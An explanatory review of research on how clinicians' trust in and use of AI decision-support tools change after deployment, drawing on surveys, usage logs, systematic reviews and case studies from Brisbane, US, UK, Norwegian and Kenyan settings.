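# How clinicians' trust in and use of AI decision support change in the months after deployment, and why early user studies miss it

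## What is meant by trust and use, and what is known about their change over time

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk score or an alert about a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed rules written by experts, such as a maximum dose for a given body weight. Newer ones use machine learning, which finds patterns in past patient data, or large language models, which write answers to questions. A system's go-live is the day a hospital or clinic switches it on for routine care. Before then, developers and hospitals often test the system with a few clinicians in a pre-deployment user study, which may be a usability session, a set of written cases, a simulation or a small pilot. These studies capture first reactions, but clinicians may then work with the system for years, and both their opinion of it and their use of it can change in that time.

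Decision support takes several forms. An alert appears when something in the patient's record meets a condition. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a known penicillin allergy, a window opens that the doctor must answer before the order goes through. A risk score shows the chance of some event, such as an elderly patient becoming delirious during a hospital stay, as a number or a colour. An image marker might draw a box around a suspected rib fracture on a chest X-ray. A language-model adviser gives a written answer, often with references, to a question the clinician types, such as "Which antibiotic for this patient, given her kidney function?"

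### Trust, reliance and uptake

Trust is a clinician's belief that they can rely on the system's output. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or interview. Reliance is acting on the output, which researchers can often determine from records, such as whether a doctor cancelled a penicillin order. An override is dismissing an alert or going against a recommendation. Uptake is the share of eligible cases in which clinicians use the system.

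Clinicians' trust in a tool can differ from their use of it. A nurse who has little trust in a sepsis score may still call the doctor every time it turns red because hospital policy requires the call. A radiologist may trust an image marker but rarely open it because it loads slowly.

A hospital cannot tell from any of the three measures whether clinicians use the system well. It needs a fourth measure, appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

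| | Clinician follows the system | Clinician rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate: the patient gets the benefit of correct advice | Under-reliance: the benefit is lost |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate: the clinician stops the error |

In an invented example to illustrate the table, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning system flags 18 of them and 82 patients without sepsis, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 18%. Values this low are common for rare conditions, because so many patients don't have the condition that even a low rate of false alarms among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. Clinicians on ward A act on all 100 alerts, so their reliance is 100%, and they start unneeded tests or antibiotics in 82 cases.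 Clinicians on ward B act on 25 alerts, the 18 correct ones and 7 false ones. Their reliance is only 25%, but they make the right choice on 93 of the 100 alerts. Clinicians on ward C also act on 25 alerts, but only 5 of these are correct, so they dismiss the alerts for 13 patients with sepsis. Wards B and C both override 75% of alerts, so a monthly report on override rates would show them as identical.

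High reliance is risky even when a system is accurate. If an image marker is right on 95 X-rays out of 100 and the radiologist agrees with it every time, all five errors go into the patients' reports. The table is also hard to fill in, because staff often learn only days later whether an alert was correct, and an order that follows an alert may be one the doctor had already decided to give.

Several terms describe how clinicians move between the cells of the table as they gain experience. A mental model is a clinician's working idea of what the system does, when it errs and what it is good for. A doctor who has concluded that a sepsis score always rises after surgery will discount it on surgical wards, rightly or wrongly. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting past a system's limits or demands, such as typing a full stop into a box that requires a reason for an override. Alert fatigue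 is a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, most of them unhelpful. It makes clinicians more likely to reject all alerts, including correct ones. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept the system's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Deskilling is the slower loss of a clinician's own ability after working with a system that does part of the task. It also makes the clinician less able to notice the system's errors.

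### Surveys and usage logs

Clinicians' stated trust in AI can differ from their use of it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries. Elsevier's summary, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), reports that 49% use AI for work. Its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), says this is 23 percentage points more than in 2024. Rai's newspaper account of the full results, *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*, reports that only 37% called AI tools trustworthy.

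Groups that trust AI tools more do not always use them more. Business Standard's *Indian clinicians trust AI more than global peers* reports that 43% of respondents in India found AI tools trustworthy, above the global figure for trust, but only 42% used them at work, below the global figure for use. Professions show a similar pattern. Elsevier's overview page, *Clinician of the Future*, reports that 41% of nurses use AI tools, compared with 57% of doctors, though 42% of nurses called the tools trustworthy, more than in the sample as a whole. One plausible reason is that use depends on what a hospital provides and what the job demands, regardless of what the individual thinks of the product.

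Some health professionals use AI even though they have little trust in it. *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 600 American health professionals by Healio, a medical news company that offers its own AI tool. In the survey, 34% had low or very low trust in AI, and 44% of this group still used it at least occasionally. That is roughly 15% of all respondents, an overlap that separate totals for trust and use would not show.

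Survey figures of this kind depend heavily on wording. Rai reports that 19% of American clinicians in Elsevier's sample found AI tools trustworthy. In the same spring, EBSCO (2026), a company that sells clinical reference products, announced that 80% of 1,000 American clinicians trusted guidance from "evidence-based" AI tools. The two groups may not differ much in outlook, since the first question was about AI in general and the second was about tools described as evidence-based. The meaning of "using AI" varies just as much. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally, but mostly for documentation and summarising text rather than for advice about a patient's treatment. Of the same physicians, 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

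Logs record what people did, so they avoid the problem of wording. In October 2026 a team from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published an analysis in *JAMA* of logs from OpenEvidence, a language-model platform that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes it as the first large study of how often clinicians use AI in patient care, who they are and what they ask. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, and treatment came up more often than diagnosis, which made up 13.9%.

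TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes logs of 271 million queries from 952,008 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5, and the share of one month's users who came back the next month rose from about 70% to 90%. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice made 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty or more. Physicians often asked about fields other than their own. About 70% of surgeons' queries, for example, had nothing to do with surgery. This matters for appropriate reliance because doctors are less able to spot a wrong answer outside their own field.

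These numbers show that use grew very fast and lasted. They do not measure uptake in the strict sense, because nobody knows how often clinicians could have asked the platform a question but did not. They are also grouped by calendar month, so the 90% return rate in 2026 mixes people in their third year of use with people in their second month. The rise could therefore come from growing attachment, a better product or a different kind of newcomer. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that information on the effect on patients is still limited.

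In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) treated heavy use as evidence of both trust and quality, calling physicians' choice of its product a sign of their trust and writing that "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them". The argument has some force where failures are visible, but physicians can only leave over errors they notice, and a fluent wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject is easy to miss. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes an independent comparison in which researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin put 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination to several systems. OpenEvidence answered 89.6% correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, 97.4%. On a second test, which measured agreement with expert clinicians, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of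 100 and the best general model 88. The researchers thought the specialised tools were probably safe for routine use, but OpenEvidence's popularity evidently did not depend on its being the most accurate tool available.

### How often clinicians use decision support when they have the choice

Clinicians seek out OpenEvidence themselves, but employers install most decision support, and clinicians use it much less. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled 55 controlled studies with 373,608 patients and 3,607 clinicians. It included only systems that clinicians were free to ignore, and measured each system's uptake as the number of times clinicians used it divided by the number of times they could have. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

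Measured uptake depends on what is counted. It was 26.1% where researchers counted single events, such as alerts that got a response, 32.9% where they counted patients or visits, and 65.6% where they counted clinicians. The last figure is high because a clinician who used the system once was counted as a user. If ten doctors see 100 eligible patients each, and eight of them try the tool on two patients each and then stop, uptake is 80% by clinician and 1.6% by patient. A hospital that reports "80% of our doctors have adopted the tool" may therefore be describing very little use.

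Kouri and colleagues also looked for features associated with higher uptake and found only two. The first was a formal check, before the trial, of whether the patient data feeding the system were available and of good quality. The odds of use were about 3.4 times as high with this check, though the confidence interval is wide (1.3 to 8.9). The second was that the project had also addressed other obstacles to the desired behaviour, such as the cost of a recommended drug. No feature of the advice itself or of the software's design was associated with higher uptake. Uptake was lower in trials whose developers had pilot-tested the system and checked its accuracy, but this may well be due to chance (p = 0.06). Kouri and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory and note that the reasons for opening a system probably differ from the reasons for following its advice.

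The average uptake of 34.2% does not describe any particular system, because nearly all the variation between the studies (99.9% on the usual statistic) came from real differences between them rather than chance. Only 12.4% of otherwise suitable trials reported uptake at all, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that uptake was lower in the rest. A more basic limit is that the average cannot show change over time, because the studies lasted ten months on average and each contributed a single number for its whole length. A tool whose use fell steadily from 60% of cases to 8% would enter the calculation at 34%, as would one whose use rose steadily from 8% to 60%.

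### Barriers and benefits by time since go-live

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, examined what influences acceptance and use at different times after go-live. They searched five databases for hospital studies from 2007 to January 2024 and kept the 67 papers that stated how long after go-live the researchers had collected their data. From each paper they extracted every factor that had influenced whether clinicians accepted or used the system, and classed it as a barrier, a facilitator or something that merely shifted the level of use, such as the clinician's profession. They sorted the factors using a standard checklist from implementation research, which has five headings: the tool itself, the workplace, the individual users, the process of introduction and the world outside the hospital.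 They had to add a heading for outcomes, meaning the effects that clinicians believed the tool to have. Finally, they grouped the factors by time since go-live.

| Time since go-live | Barriers counted | Helps counted | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 80 | 146 | Little insight into how the tool works, too little support for users, slower work; reports of benefits increase month by month |
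| 7–12 months | 55 | 78 | Users more skilled; first real doubts about the data fed into the tool; delays in care and new system-related errors |
| 1–2 years | 46 | 33 | Poor fit with other software and with the working day; fewer remarks about outcomes, good or bad |
| 2–5 years | 18 | 14 | Clinicians combine the advice with their own judgement and reject what does not fit |
| Over 5 years | 20 | 19 | Workarounds; alert fatigue, and relief from it after changes to the alerts; requests for redesign |

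Clinicians complained in the first months about poor links to the electronic record and poor fit with their routines, and they still did so up to two years in. Newton and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to deal with these problems soon after they appear. Complaints about lacking the skill to use the system declined after six months, so unfamiliarity seemed to resolve partly on its own.

Delays in care and new errors caused by the system appeared only in studies from 7 to 12 months after deployment. Newton and colleagues suggest that clinicians need experience before they can recognise such problems. In one of their studies, on chemotherapy prescribing, clinicians grew more watchful of the system's automatic steps the longer they used it. If that reading is correct, a hospital that surveys its staff at three months and then stops will record early complaints and enthusiasm but miss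 the safety problems. The evidence is thin, though, because only a dozen systems were studied in this period, and a few error-prone ones would produce the same pattern.

After the first year, barriers outnumber helps. They make up 35% of the combined count in the first six months, 41% in the next six, and between 51% and 58% in later periods. Much of the early surplus of helps consists of perceived benefits, which clinicians rarely mention after the first year, so the shift does not establish that systems get worse with age. Newton and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the drop in mentions of benefits. Clinicians may stop noticing a tool once it becomes routine, and so neither praise nor blame it, or researchers who arrive late may not ask about results.

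The review is mildly reassuring about automation bias. Several studies from the second to fifth years describe clinicians who compared the system's advice with their own experience and rejected it when the two disagreed. Only a few studies, all from the first year, mention over-reliance, and only as a possible problem. But the systems in the later studies advised on insulin doses, antibiotics and chemotherapy, where a doctor usually has a view before reading the advice. A radiologist looking for a faint shadow may not have one. The studies' methods also limit the evidence, because clinicians can describe their caution in an interview but not the errors they accepted without noticing. About half of the 67 papers used questionnaires and a third used interviews, while only 19% analysed data from the system itself.

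The review's main weakness, which Newton and colleagues acknowledge, is that it compares different systems at different ages instead of following one system as it ages. The measurements are also concentrated early, with 33 of the 70 falling in the first six months and only 5 between the second and fifth years. The mix of systems changes too. Studies from the first six months cover sepsis warnings, chest X-ray readers, dashboards and checklists, while six of the eleven studies from beyond the fifth year cover medication alerts, the type of decision support best known for causing alert fatigue. Fatigue and workarounds may therefore look like late developments partly because the oldest systems are the ones that cause them. Survival could also bias the results, since a disliked tool that a hospital switched off in its second year would be missing from the figures for year six.

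The gap is even wider for machine learning. Of the review's 13 studies of purely machine-learning systems, ten were done in the first year after go-live. The other three cover vancomycin dosing for children and blood transfusion. The review's evidence on the second year and beyond therefore comes almost entirely from fixed-rule software.

Staff turnover also makes changes in trust hard to interpret. Only one of the 67 papers considered the effect of clinicians rotating in and out, and none looked at how newcomers take up a system that their colleagues already know. If trust on a ward is higher in year five than in year one, the same people may have changed their minds, or different people may be answering. This matters in practice if first impressions last. *Identifying clinicians' needs for the acceptance and use*, Newton's doctoral thesis based on interviews and reviews, found that early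 impressions strongly influenced long-term use. It also found that settled habits could still break down when a hospital changed the software or routines around a tool but not the tool itself. Researchers have to follow one system in one place and measure it more than once to tell whether clinicians changed their minds, the staff changed, or the system changed.

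## A chest-CT reading aid in a Brisbane hospital, from a year before go-live to a year after

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed one AI system at a large public hospital in Brisbane. They interviewed radiology staff in the year before go-live, during an eight-week rollout and in the year after it. The system was a commercial product that Australia's regulator had approved as a diagnostic tool. It receives each CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections through the body, straight from the scanner, and its neural networks search the images for possible abnormalities. In the chest, these are often nodules, small spots in the lung that are usually harmless but can be early cancer. The system adds marked-up images to the scan, and the radiologist decides what to report.

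In 2021 four radiologists at the hospital had tried the tool and informally reported good experiences. This suggested that users could like it, but not that a whole department would use it. The 43 interviews lasted about 40 minutes each, with 16 before go-live, 9 during the rollout and 18 afterwards. Registrars (doctors training as specialists) gave 20 of them, consultants (qualified specialists) gave 16, and radiographers (who take the images) gave 7.

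Naicker and colleagues sorted the answers using the NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) framework. It groups the influences on a new health technology under seven headings: the patient's condition, the technology, its value, the people who adopt it, the organisation, the wider context and adaptation over time.

### From hopes of saved time to selective use

Before go-live, staff mainly hoped to save time. One consultant thought help with finishing reports would make registrars happier at work, and another expected the tool to show which scans to read first. A registrar said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Their doubts had more to do with the hospital than with the software. The researchers counted 56 barriers in these interviews, and 26 concerned the organisation, such as a lack of training or planning. Staff had seen earlier systems arrive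 with little support, and one consultant knew of no way to report a problem. Another consultant worried about the output and warned that a reader "could spend all day circling these things".

Both worries proved justified during the rollout. A registrar remembered only one meeting at which staff heard that the tool was coming. The vendor gave a demonstration partway through the eight weeks, but not everyone attended, and some staff did not know that the system was live. Those who looked at its output found extra series of images at the end of the scan and tables whose purpose they did not understand. The tool also marked many things that were not nodules. Radiologists feel a legal duty to review whatever is on the screen, one consultant explained, so someone has to check each false mark and decide whether to mention it.

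A few people found the tool useful at this stage. One registrar used it to pick out urgent scans when there was a backlog. But staffing improved during the study and the backlog eased, so the tool lost some of its appeal for a reason unrelated to its performance. Technical problems also kept uptake low during the rollout, so the nine interviews from those weeks probably reflect little hands-on experience.

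In the year after the rollout, consultants' opinions of the tool divided. Some searched for nodules themselves and then compared their findings with the tool's. One used it as a checklist for complicated scans, and another usually wrote the report before opening the output and rarely changed the report afterwards. Checking the output after a full reading may catch a missed nodule, but it adds time, so these consultants had found a different benefit from the one they had hoped for. Other consultants ignored the tool. One complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel, and another that verifying "each little dot" slowed the work down.

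In these later interviews, radiologists described workarounds that each had developed individually. The tool's images did not always arrive with the scan, and their order differed from scanner to scanner. One consultant therefore held finished reports back for a few hours before signing them, in case the tool's results added to or contradicted them, which made the ward wait longer. Other radiologists changed the order of their tasks, reported scans in batches or skipped the kinds of marks they had come to regard as worthless. One consultant used the marks only to locate a finding and then returned to the original images, because the tool's version hid some of the detail. A manager who looked only at reporting times might have noticed the delay from the held-back reports but would not have known the reason for it.

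Naicker and colleagues conclude that the bad start had a lasting effect. Distrust continued even after the hospital solved some of the problems with connecting the tool to its other software. Their conclusion agrees with Newton's thesis, which found that early impressions strongly influenced long-term use. But the Brisbane interviews are weak evidence for it, because complaints about accuracy, reliability and speed also continued. A consultant who distrusted the tool ten months after go-live may have been reacting to that week's false marks rather than those of the first month. Staff also rotated often, so some people interviewed late may have missed the rollout. Comparing staff who lived through the rollout with staff who joined after the fixes would help separate the two explanations.

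### Why the raw counts mislead

The researchers counted the barriers to adoption and the enablers, meaning anything that helped it, in each phase. The number of barriers per interview fell by about a quarter after the rollout. The total number held steady until the end of the rollout and then rose by half, but the researchers held twice as many interviews after the rollout as during it, and more interviews produce more remarks of every kind.

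| | Year before | Eight-week rollout | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Technology barriers per interview | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Organisation barriers per interview | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Adopter barriers per interview | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

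On this measure, complaints peaked during the rollout, then fell by a quarter but stayed above their starting level. Enablers increased slowly throughout. In the last phase, two-thirds of the enablers concerned the technology, mostly because staff found it useful as a second check.

The bottom row, "adopters", is the most relevant to trust. Before go-live, the barriers in it were mainly about who would be liable if the AI made a mistake. By the last phase, they were mainly about distrust and reluctance to rely on the tool, and they had become more frequent while technical complaints declined. This fits the claim that distrust outlasted the technical faults, but the evidence is only 13 barriers in 18 interviews.

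The corrected figures are also rough. If the researchers counted each distinct problem only once per phase, later interviews would add fewer new ones, and dividing by the number of interviews would understate the problems in phases with more interviews. The mix of people interviewed also changed, because radiographers gave a quarter of the interviews before go-live but only one of the nine during the rollout. Counting gives an awkward image order the same weight as a stream of false positives. Naicker and colleagues use the totals only as a descriptive aid.

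The study covers only one hospital, and only 9 people gave interviews in more than one phase, so the differences between phases may partly reflect differences between the people interviewed. It has no usage logs, so it can't show what share of radiologists opened the tool's output, or whether that share changed during the year. The researchers also didn't compare the tool's marks with patients' eventual diagnoses, so the consultants who ignored the tool may have been right.

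### Why some radiologists question AI results and others ignore them

In Brisbane, users and non-users of the tool worked side by side. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) found a similar division between departments of one large American teaching hospital. Over ten months, the researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Chest radiologists used an AI tool to find lung nodules on CT scans, breast radiologists used one to find signs of cancer on mammograms, and children's radiologists used one to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. All of them formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result. The tools had performed well in published tests, but their results came without explanations, and in every department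 they differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases observed.

The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking up older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call such steps "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist saw three marks on spots he had not flagged, accepted two and rejected the third. The radiologists felt surer of their conclusions afterwards, even when they overruled the tool. When the software failed one afternoon, a chest radiologist messaged and then telephoned the technician, put the case aside and only reluctantly finished it without the AI result.

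The breast radiologists glanced at the marks and dismissed most of them as false positives. Each radiologist read more than 100 patients' images a day, spending under three minutes on each case, and after years of unexplained marks they had decided that checking was not worth the time. The children's radiologists had been eager to try their tool, but they did not investigate in depth when its results differed from their own either. Lebovitz and colleagues describe both groups as either ignoring the AI result or accepting it without much reflection.

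Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the chest radiologists were also overworked. The observations suggest two other reasons. First, the chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and the tool's marks could help them avoid that. The breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant, and a mark without an explanation did little to settle that question. Second, a CT scan offers many more ways to examine a suspicious spot than a mammogram does, so a chest radiologist could often find out for herself why the tool had marked it.

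Several Brisbane radiologists gave up on their tool, although they did the same job as the American chest radiologists and both groups disagreed with many of their tool's marks. One likely reason is that checking the marks took more effort in Brisbane, where radiologists had to scroll through extra series that sometimes arrived late. In the American hospital, one click immediately brought up the first marked spot. The American chest department had also owned its tool for several years. The Brisbane tool may simply have been less accurate, but neither study measured this.

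Patients do not always do better when clinicians question the AI's output, or worse when they dismiss it. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the AI had not marked. A colleague who examined the new images a week later judged it harmless. Following the AI might have spared the patient the extra visit, but the hospital did not have full information on patients' later health, so Lebovitz and colleagues could not establish which judgment had been right.

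A radiologist's trust also helps little if the doctor who ordered the scan does not share it. For *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology*, Strohm, Hehakaya and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at seven Dutch hospitals about AI in radiology, particularly a bone-age tool. In three of the hospitals, the doctors who had requested the X-rays distrusted the tool's estimate and remeasured every scan by hand. The radiology department's logs would have recorded those cases as normal use.

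### How confidence grew in British and American hospitals

A lung-nodule tool called Veye had a much better reception in Britain. For *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (2023), Farič, Hinder and colleagues interviewed 39 people in 2022, including 22 who worked in hospitals that used or were introducing the tool and 12 patients. Some hospitals had used it for six months and others for over five years. Clinicians reported becoming familiar with it within three months at most and growing more confident with experience.

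They had also learned where the tool was weak. It could miss even large growths in the middle of the chest, where the lungs meet the major blood vessels, and it sometimes struggled with growths inside the main airways. Radiologists who knew this searched those areas themselves with particular care. When the output was slow to arrive, a registrar on call, unlike the Brisbane consultant, read the scan without waiting for it.

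Experience also made radiologists check less. One said he no longer manipulated the images to make nodules stand out, because he knew the system would pick them up. This saves time and may be safe if the tool misses very little, but it removes a check that could reveal a miss. At one hospital, a system upgrade disrupted the tool's configuration and made it perform worse. A radiologist who had stopped searching thoroughly would be slower to notice such a fault.

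The British hospitals had several advantages over Brisbane. Veye's results appeared in the image viewer that radiologists already used, and its developer would adjust the sensitivity to suit a hospital's patients. The developer also provided training and a project manager who dealt with complaints. Farič and colleagues doubt the developer could keep providing this much help if many more hospitals bought the product. The hospitals used the tool free of charge during the trial. The sample probably favoured satisfied users, because all but two of the clinicians already used the tool regularly in screening programmes, the developer's project manager supplied the first contacts, and 27 clinicians never replied. The study did not measure confidence at different times, so its evidence that confidence grew comes from clinicians' memories.

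*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses the kind of records that were missing in Brisbane and Britain. It covers 117,063 chest scans read by 389 radiologists in an American hospital system. The system's AI tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year after go-live and 12% in the second, and the rate then levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

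Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether rejections fell because radiologists learned that the tool was right more often than they had thought, or because they stopped checking it, which would be automation bias. Telling these apart requires knowing how many of the findings were false. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of every 100 positive findings were false. Radiologists who rejected 30 would have dismissed at least 15 real clots, while those who rejected 12 would have accepted at least 3 false ones, so the change would be an improvement overall. If 30 in 100 were false, the same change would mean that at least 18 false findings went unchallenged. Patient death rates were roughly the same before and after the tool arrived, but they are too crude a measure to settle the question. The vendor also improved the interface during these years, which may have raised acceptance without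 changing the radiologists' judgement.

Individual radiologists varied widely around the average. Even after five years, some rejected half of the positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. The software also recorded when a radiologist moved the pointer over an alert, a rough sign of attention. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive findings, compared with 81% for those who did it for 8% of alerts and 81% for those who did it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the 8% group passed over the alerts without much thought, while the 45% group examined them closely and found reasons to disagree.

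### What local validation did for trust in Norway

The Brisbane department went live with little evidence beyond the good opinion of four colleagues. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian health trust with four hospitals and an infirmary, first tested its tool on its own patients' images. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, followed the project from the search for a product in 2020 to the first year of use in 2024. They conducted 65 individual interviews, speaking to some people two or three times, and observed meetings and daily work. The product, BoneView, looks for fractures on X-rays. It already had the European safety mark and was in use in other countries, but before go-live the Norwegian clinicians did not trust its quality and wanted evidence from their own hospitals.

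The trust therefore ran BoneView on 1,600 existing images at the first hospital and on about 300 at the others. Its accuracy was close to the vendor's claim and almost as good as the radiologists', and it found some fractures that the radiologists had missed. Severinsen and colleagues report that this reassured the users, and they consider trust in the tool's quality the most important factor in the project's success. The vendor had already supplied similar figures, so clinicians seem to have valued the test because their own hospital had produced the evidence, from patients like theirs.

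Validation was one of several differences from Brisbane. Radiologists had helped to choose the product, and each hospital held workshops before go-live to plan the new workflow. The risk was also lower, because a radiologist still checked every X-ray the next day and could call back a patient whose fracture the tool had missed. Any of these differences might have raised trust without validation on the 1,600 images. The evaluators also shared their findings with the project team during the project, and their early interviews with radiologists had pointed to the need for local testing.

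Radiographers became the main users, although nobody had consulted them before the tool arrived. They now send patients with a positive result to an orthopaedic doctor and most patients with a negative result home, and ask a radiologist about doubtful results. In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home immediately, and patients saved about 55 days of waiting in total, or a little under an hour each if all of that time belonged to those 1,500. Many radiographers welcomed the larger role, but some objected that they had not been trained or paid for it. The tool also took one to five minutes to analyse an image, a noticeable delay for staff who might take 60 X-rays in a shift.

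The radiologists were cautiously optimistic at first, and over the four years they became more open to AI, including more advanced tools. Severinsen and colleagues found the NASSS framework useful for identifying obstacles but poor at showing how users' opinions and routines changed, even though one of its seven headings is adaptation over time. Some staff worried that users would trust BoneView more than their own judgement, and radiologists feared that trainees who read fewer routine X-rays would not develop the skills they needed. The interviews ended about a year after go-live, which was too soon to tell whether either had happened.

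## A language-model adviser in Kenyan primary care: growing use, ignored warnings and a randomised trial

Penda Health, a private company with a social mission, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that see more than 1,000 patients a day. In February 2024 it gave its clinicians AI Consult, a language-model adviser built into the patient record. Researchers have studied it more fully than the radiology tools in Brisbane or Britain. They have usage logs from the first month, counts of the warnings clinicians ignored and a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes.

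Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who in Kenya study for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda had already tried fixed-rule reminders for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the reminders' introduction, helped by other quality work. But the rules covered only a small part of what clinical officers treat.

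### The first version: a button for advice

In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician pressed a button during the visit, and the software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model. The clinician could ask for a comprehensive answer of several paragraphs, a summary of at most one paragraph, or a treatment plan for the diagnosis. In September 2024 Penda added a fourth option, which commented on the quality of the notes.

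Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of all 258,106 visits from 1 February to 1 October 2024 and gathered the views of 42 staff. Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 visits (21.7%), and use rose from 4% of visits at the start to 47% at the end.

| Month of 2024 | Uses of the tool | Summary only | Comprehensive only | Treatment plan only |
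|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1,871 | 60% | 16% | 2% |
| March | 3,568 | 39% | 15% | 33% |
| April | 3,164 | 35% | 16% | 37% |
| May | 5,156 | 39% | 18% | 31% |
| June | 8,858 | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| July | 14,939 | 51% | 13% | 21% |
| August | 17,095 | 55% | 11% | 16% |
| September | 20,085 | 58% | 9% | 15% |

Most of the remaining uses combined several options. Obong'o and colleagues label the monthly figures as visits, but the figures add up to the number of requests sent to the model (about 75,500), and a clinician could send more than one request per visit.

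Use fell slightly in April, so clinicians would have appeared to be losing interest at the end of a three-month pilot. By July, monthly use was almost five times as high as in April. Clinicians increasingly preferred the summary, which Penda had created because early users found the answers too long for a busy clinic. The comprehensive answer's share of requests fell, but the number of requests for it rose from 305 in February to 1,731 in September. Some clinicians saved it for difficult cases or for learning.

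Measured uptake again depends on which visits researchers count. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations from July to September. Obong’o and colleagues report uptake at that level only for the end of the quarter, probably because they divided by all visits, including types in which clinicians rarely asked for advice, such as laboratory visits. Clinics also differed. In September, uptake was 81% at one clinic and 41% at another, although both had the same software and employer.

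### Why clinicians pressed the button, and why they did not

Seven of the people Obong’o and colleagues interviewed remembered fearing at first that the tool might replace them, or doubting that it would add anything to their own judgement. Clinicians said their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements in usability. One had attended more than three training sessions, led first by physicians and then by IT staff.

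Obong'o and colleagues think this growing confidence probably explains the rise in use, though confidence may have been as much a result of use as a cause. Improvements to the product are a less likely explanation here than in many other cases, because the options hardly changed before September. But the model itself may have changed, since Obong'o and colleagues call it GPT-4 and the safety study names GPT-4o, a later model. The logs recorded the clinic and date of each visit but not the clinician, so the researchers could not tell whether the same people used the tool more often or more people began to use it.

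Clinicians often did not press the button when a case looked familiar. Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, says in Park's magazine article *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (2025) that clinicians did not always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need guidance. Slow internet connections discouraged some, and others had seen the tool recommend drugs that are not sold in Kenya or mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

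Obong'o and colleagues attribute part of the low use to overconfidence, meaning that clinicians did not ask for help when it would have benefited them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not check the quality of care in visits where clinicians did not ask. Some clinicians may have been right not to, for example when treating yet another common cold.

Clinicians could rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive, with only about 120 negative ratings in eight months. Satisfied users may be more willing to rate. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the answers were more critical.

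### What clinicians did with the advice

For the safety study, 30 doctors in Kenya reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked the model for a comprehensive answer. They judged that 99% of the answers followed local guidelines, but 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate content. In one case the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Clinicians made no change to their notes in 62% of the visits, a minor change in 24% and a major one in 13%.

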